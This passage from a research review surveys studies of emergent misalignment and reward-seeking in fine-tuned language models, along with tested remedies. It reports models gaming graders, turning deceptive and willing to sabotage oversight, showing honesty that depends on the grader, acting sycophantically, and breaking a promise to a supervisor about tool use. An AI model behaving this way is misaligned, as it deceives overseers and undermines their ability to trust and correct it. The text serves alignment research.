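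Size may not explain all of this, because the larger models may have been trained at learning rates that changed them more. Schreiber and Goldstein used a standard rule to set a separate learning rate for each model, and cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of its misalignment.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions from the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, the shift is

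Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5. The table shows the average shift for each model.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |

Model family mattered more than size in this experiment. Ministral shifted about two and a half times as much as a Gemma model of nearly the same size, while the two Gemma 3 models shifted by almost the same amount. Ministral shifted the most, but it also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may come from general damage. Qwen3.8, at the other extreme, may have been unaffected because the fine-tuning method left a large part of its unusual architecture untouched. Domingues and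 colleagues used one seed for each combination of model and dataset.

The two studies are compatible, because the trend that Schreiber and Goldstein found depends on models much larger than any in the table. The training data also matter. Insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions across the models in the table. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nadaf got rates of 1.8% to 5.2% with insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% with the educational version, the reverse of what Betley's team had found. Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it, although the effect was stronger in larger models (a correlation of 0.90) and some test questions were close to the subject of the training. A researcher with only small models could therefore have missed the effect with insecure code but found it easily with bad advice.

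A single rate can also make two models look more alike than they are. Domingues and colleagues compared fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the eight questions. In a typical pair, the two models' shifts differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest apart. Large differences were most often in deception.

### Learning the task before the misbehaviour

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints from within the fine-tuning runs, which lasted about 40 steps. By the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable, the models had learned an average of 93% of what they would learn about writing insecure code. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping at that checkpoint kept at least 90% of the task performance. Betley's team had already compared emergent misalignment to grokking, and the order is similar, with the narrow task learned first and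 the broader change coming later.

These figures make early stopping look more reliable than it is. Schreiber and Goldstein treated a checkpoint as safe if it was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart, so a slightly worse checkpoint could still count as safe. With medical advice, misalignment did not appear until about 39% of the way through training, but no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of the task performance.

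### A persona inside the model

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about cars can make it recommend robbing a bank. One explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of character, and that narrow training strengthens a bad one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found an internal direction that mediates the effect in an open model. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for something similar in GPT-4o. They ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning, then tested the top 1,000 by strengthening each one. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect on misalignment. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature that became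 less active in misaligned models. Strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1%.

Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful training. He gave an unmodified 14-billion-parameter model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences defined a small subspace, and the subspaces from four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than chance would explain. If the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, removing it from an activation x means replacing x with

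x − PPᵀx

Removing the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Misalignment may therefore have fallen to zero because the model never learned the advice, rather than because it learned the advice without generalising from it.

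Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a weaker effect in a misaligned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Removing one direction lowered the misalignment rate from 21% to 10%, so either other parts of the model contributed or the direction was imperfect. Persona representations with a causal effect therefore occur in at least two sizes of open model and in GPT-4o. They have a similar function across these models, but because the teams found them by different methods, it is unclear how similar the mechanisms are in detail.

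### More ordinary training

Developers do not train commercial assistants on thousands of deliberately bad answers, so the experiments Wang's team ran with more realistic data are especially important. Models that learned to exploit flaws in the grading of real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Incorrect material written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Domingues and colleagues cite later work by MacDiarmid and colleagues that induced emergent misalignment through reward hacking in production reinforcement learning.

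In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This could lead a model to misbehave without training on any examples of bad behaviour, because it may learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model looks the same as a well-behaved one.

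### Giving checkpoints opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a particular coding style and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. Their measure is

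grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader likes it) − (rate when the grader dislikes it)

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap. The experiment uses two copies trained on opposite sets of articles because articles praising a style might make any model use it more. Both sets cover both styles and differ only in which authority prefers which style.

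The team applied this to several checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which was trained for capabilities but not for safety. The gap grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When neither authority was a grader, the gap stayed small and changed less. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model could complete its task only by using a tool it had promised a supervisor not to use.

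To check the measurement, the team trained three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for each. The average gap was 33 points in the unmodified model and 86 in a version trained to exploit its grader. The gap changed much less in a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which matched its trainers' view that it had learned the behaviour less deeply. Since even the unmodified model had a positive gap, such a gap alone does not show that somebody has trained a model to cheat.

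This experiment avoids one weakness of most model organisms, since nobody trained o3 to seek reward. However, it compares amounts of training rather than model sizes, covers only one run, and does not test whether later safety training removes the tendency. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ in too many ways to say why. As evidence from a production model, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. This is only indirect support, because a model can be aware of its grader without trying to please it.

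### How training spreads a trait

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

A standard simplified model of selection, separate from the framework itself, shows how such a pressure can act. Let p be the share of attempts that show a trait, and let d be the extra reward those attempts earn on average. Then

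dp/dt = p(1 − p)d

A strategy that works in only one of ten equally common environments gets a tenth of the training, so it takes ten times as long to spread there. A strategy that works in all ten is reinforced in every environment, as long as what the model learns in one carries over to the others. The equation also shows that a trait which never appears (p = 0) cannot spread, however much reward it would earn. Testing a small model that never uses a strategy therefore reveals little about whether the strategy would spread in a larger model that occasionally uses it.

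Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework in several training pipelines and models, and the results support its description of how trait rates change. Forecasting which traits a new run will produce is a harder test, because the developer would have to know in advance how often each trait occurs and how much reward it earns.

### Remedies tested on larger models

A remedy can appear to work for reasons unrelated to the unwanted behaviour. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery, but attributes much of it to differences in the length of the training responses. Once the researchers removed those differences, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

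Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, searched for remedies on a much larger scale. They targeted ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and unsafe responses to disguised harmful requests, in ordinary open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers did not have to create these failures, so the main doubt is whether the remedies work on larger models.

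For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. Each method could run for about 30 minutes on one processor and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The agents tried to close the gap between the original score and a perfect one on three to five benchmarks at once. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) without a significant loss on three capability tests. They also beat the original models on benchmarks the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

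The best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures that the researchers made proposals for. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each AI score was the best of about 150 attempts.

The team then applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, up to 14 billion parameters, and the gains held for all ten failures. The larger model came from the same family in six cases and from a different one in the other four. Changing the family makes it harder to isolate the effect of size, but it shows that those methods are not tied to one family. The team trained each larger model afresh with the same method, so the results show that the procedure carried over.

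Work on still larger models used new searches, so it shows that the agents can find remedies at that scale, but not that the small-model remedies would work there. Agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The fully trained released model closed 72%. The search optimised this kind of score directly, so the result may overstate the improvement.

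Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of these gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers would need to know this because o3 became more sensitive to its grader during that kind of training.
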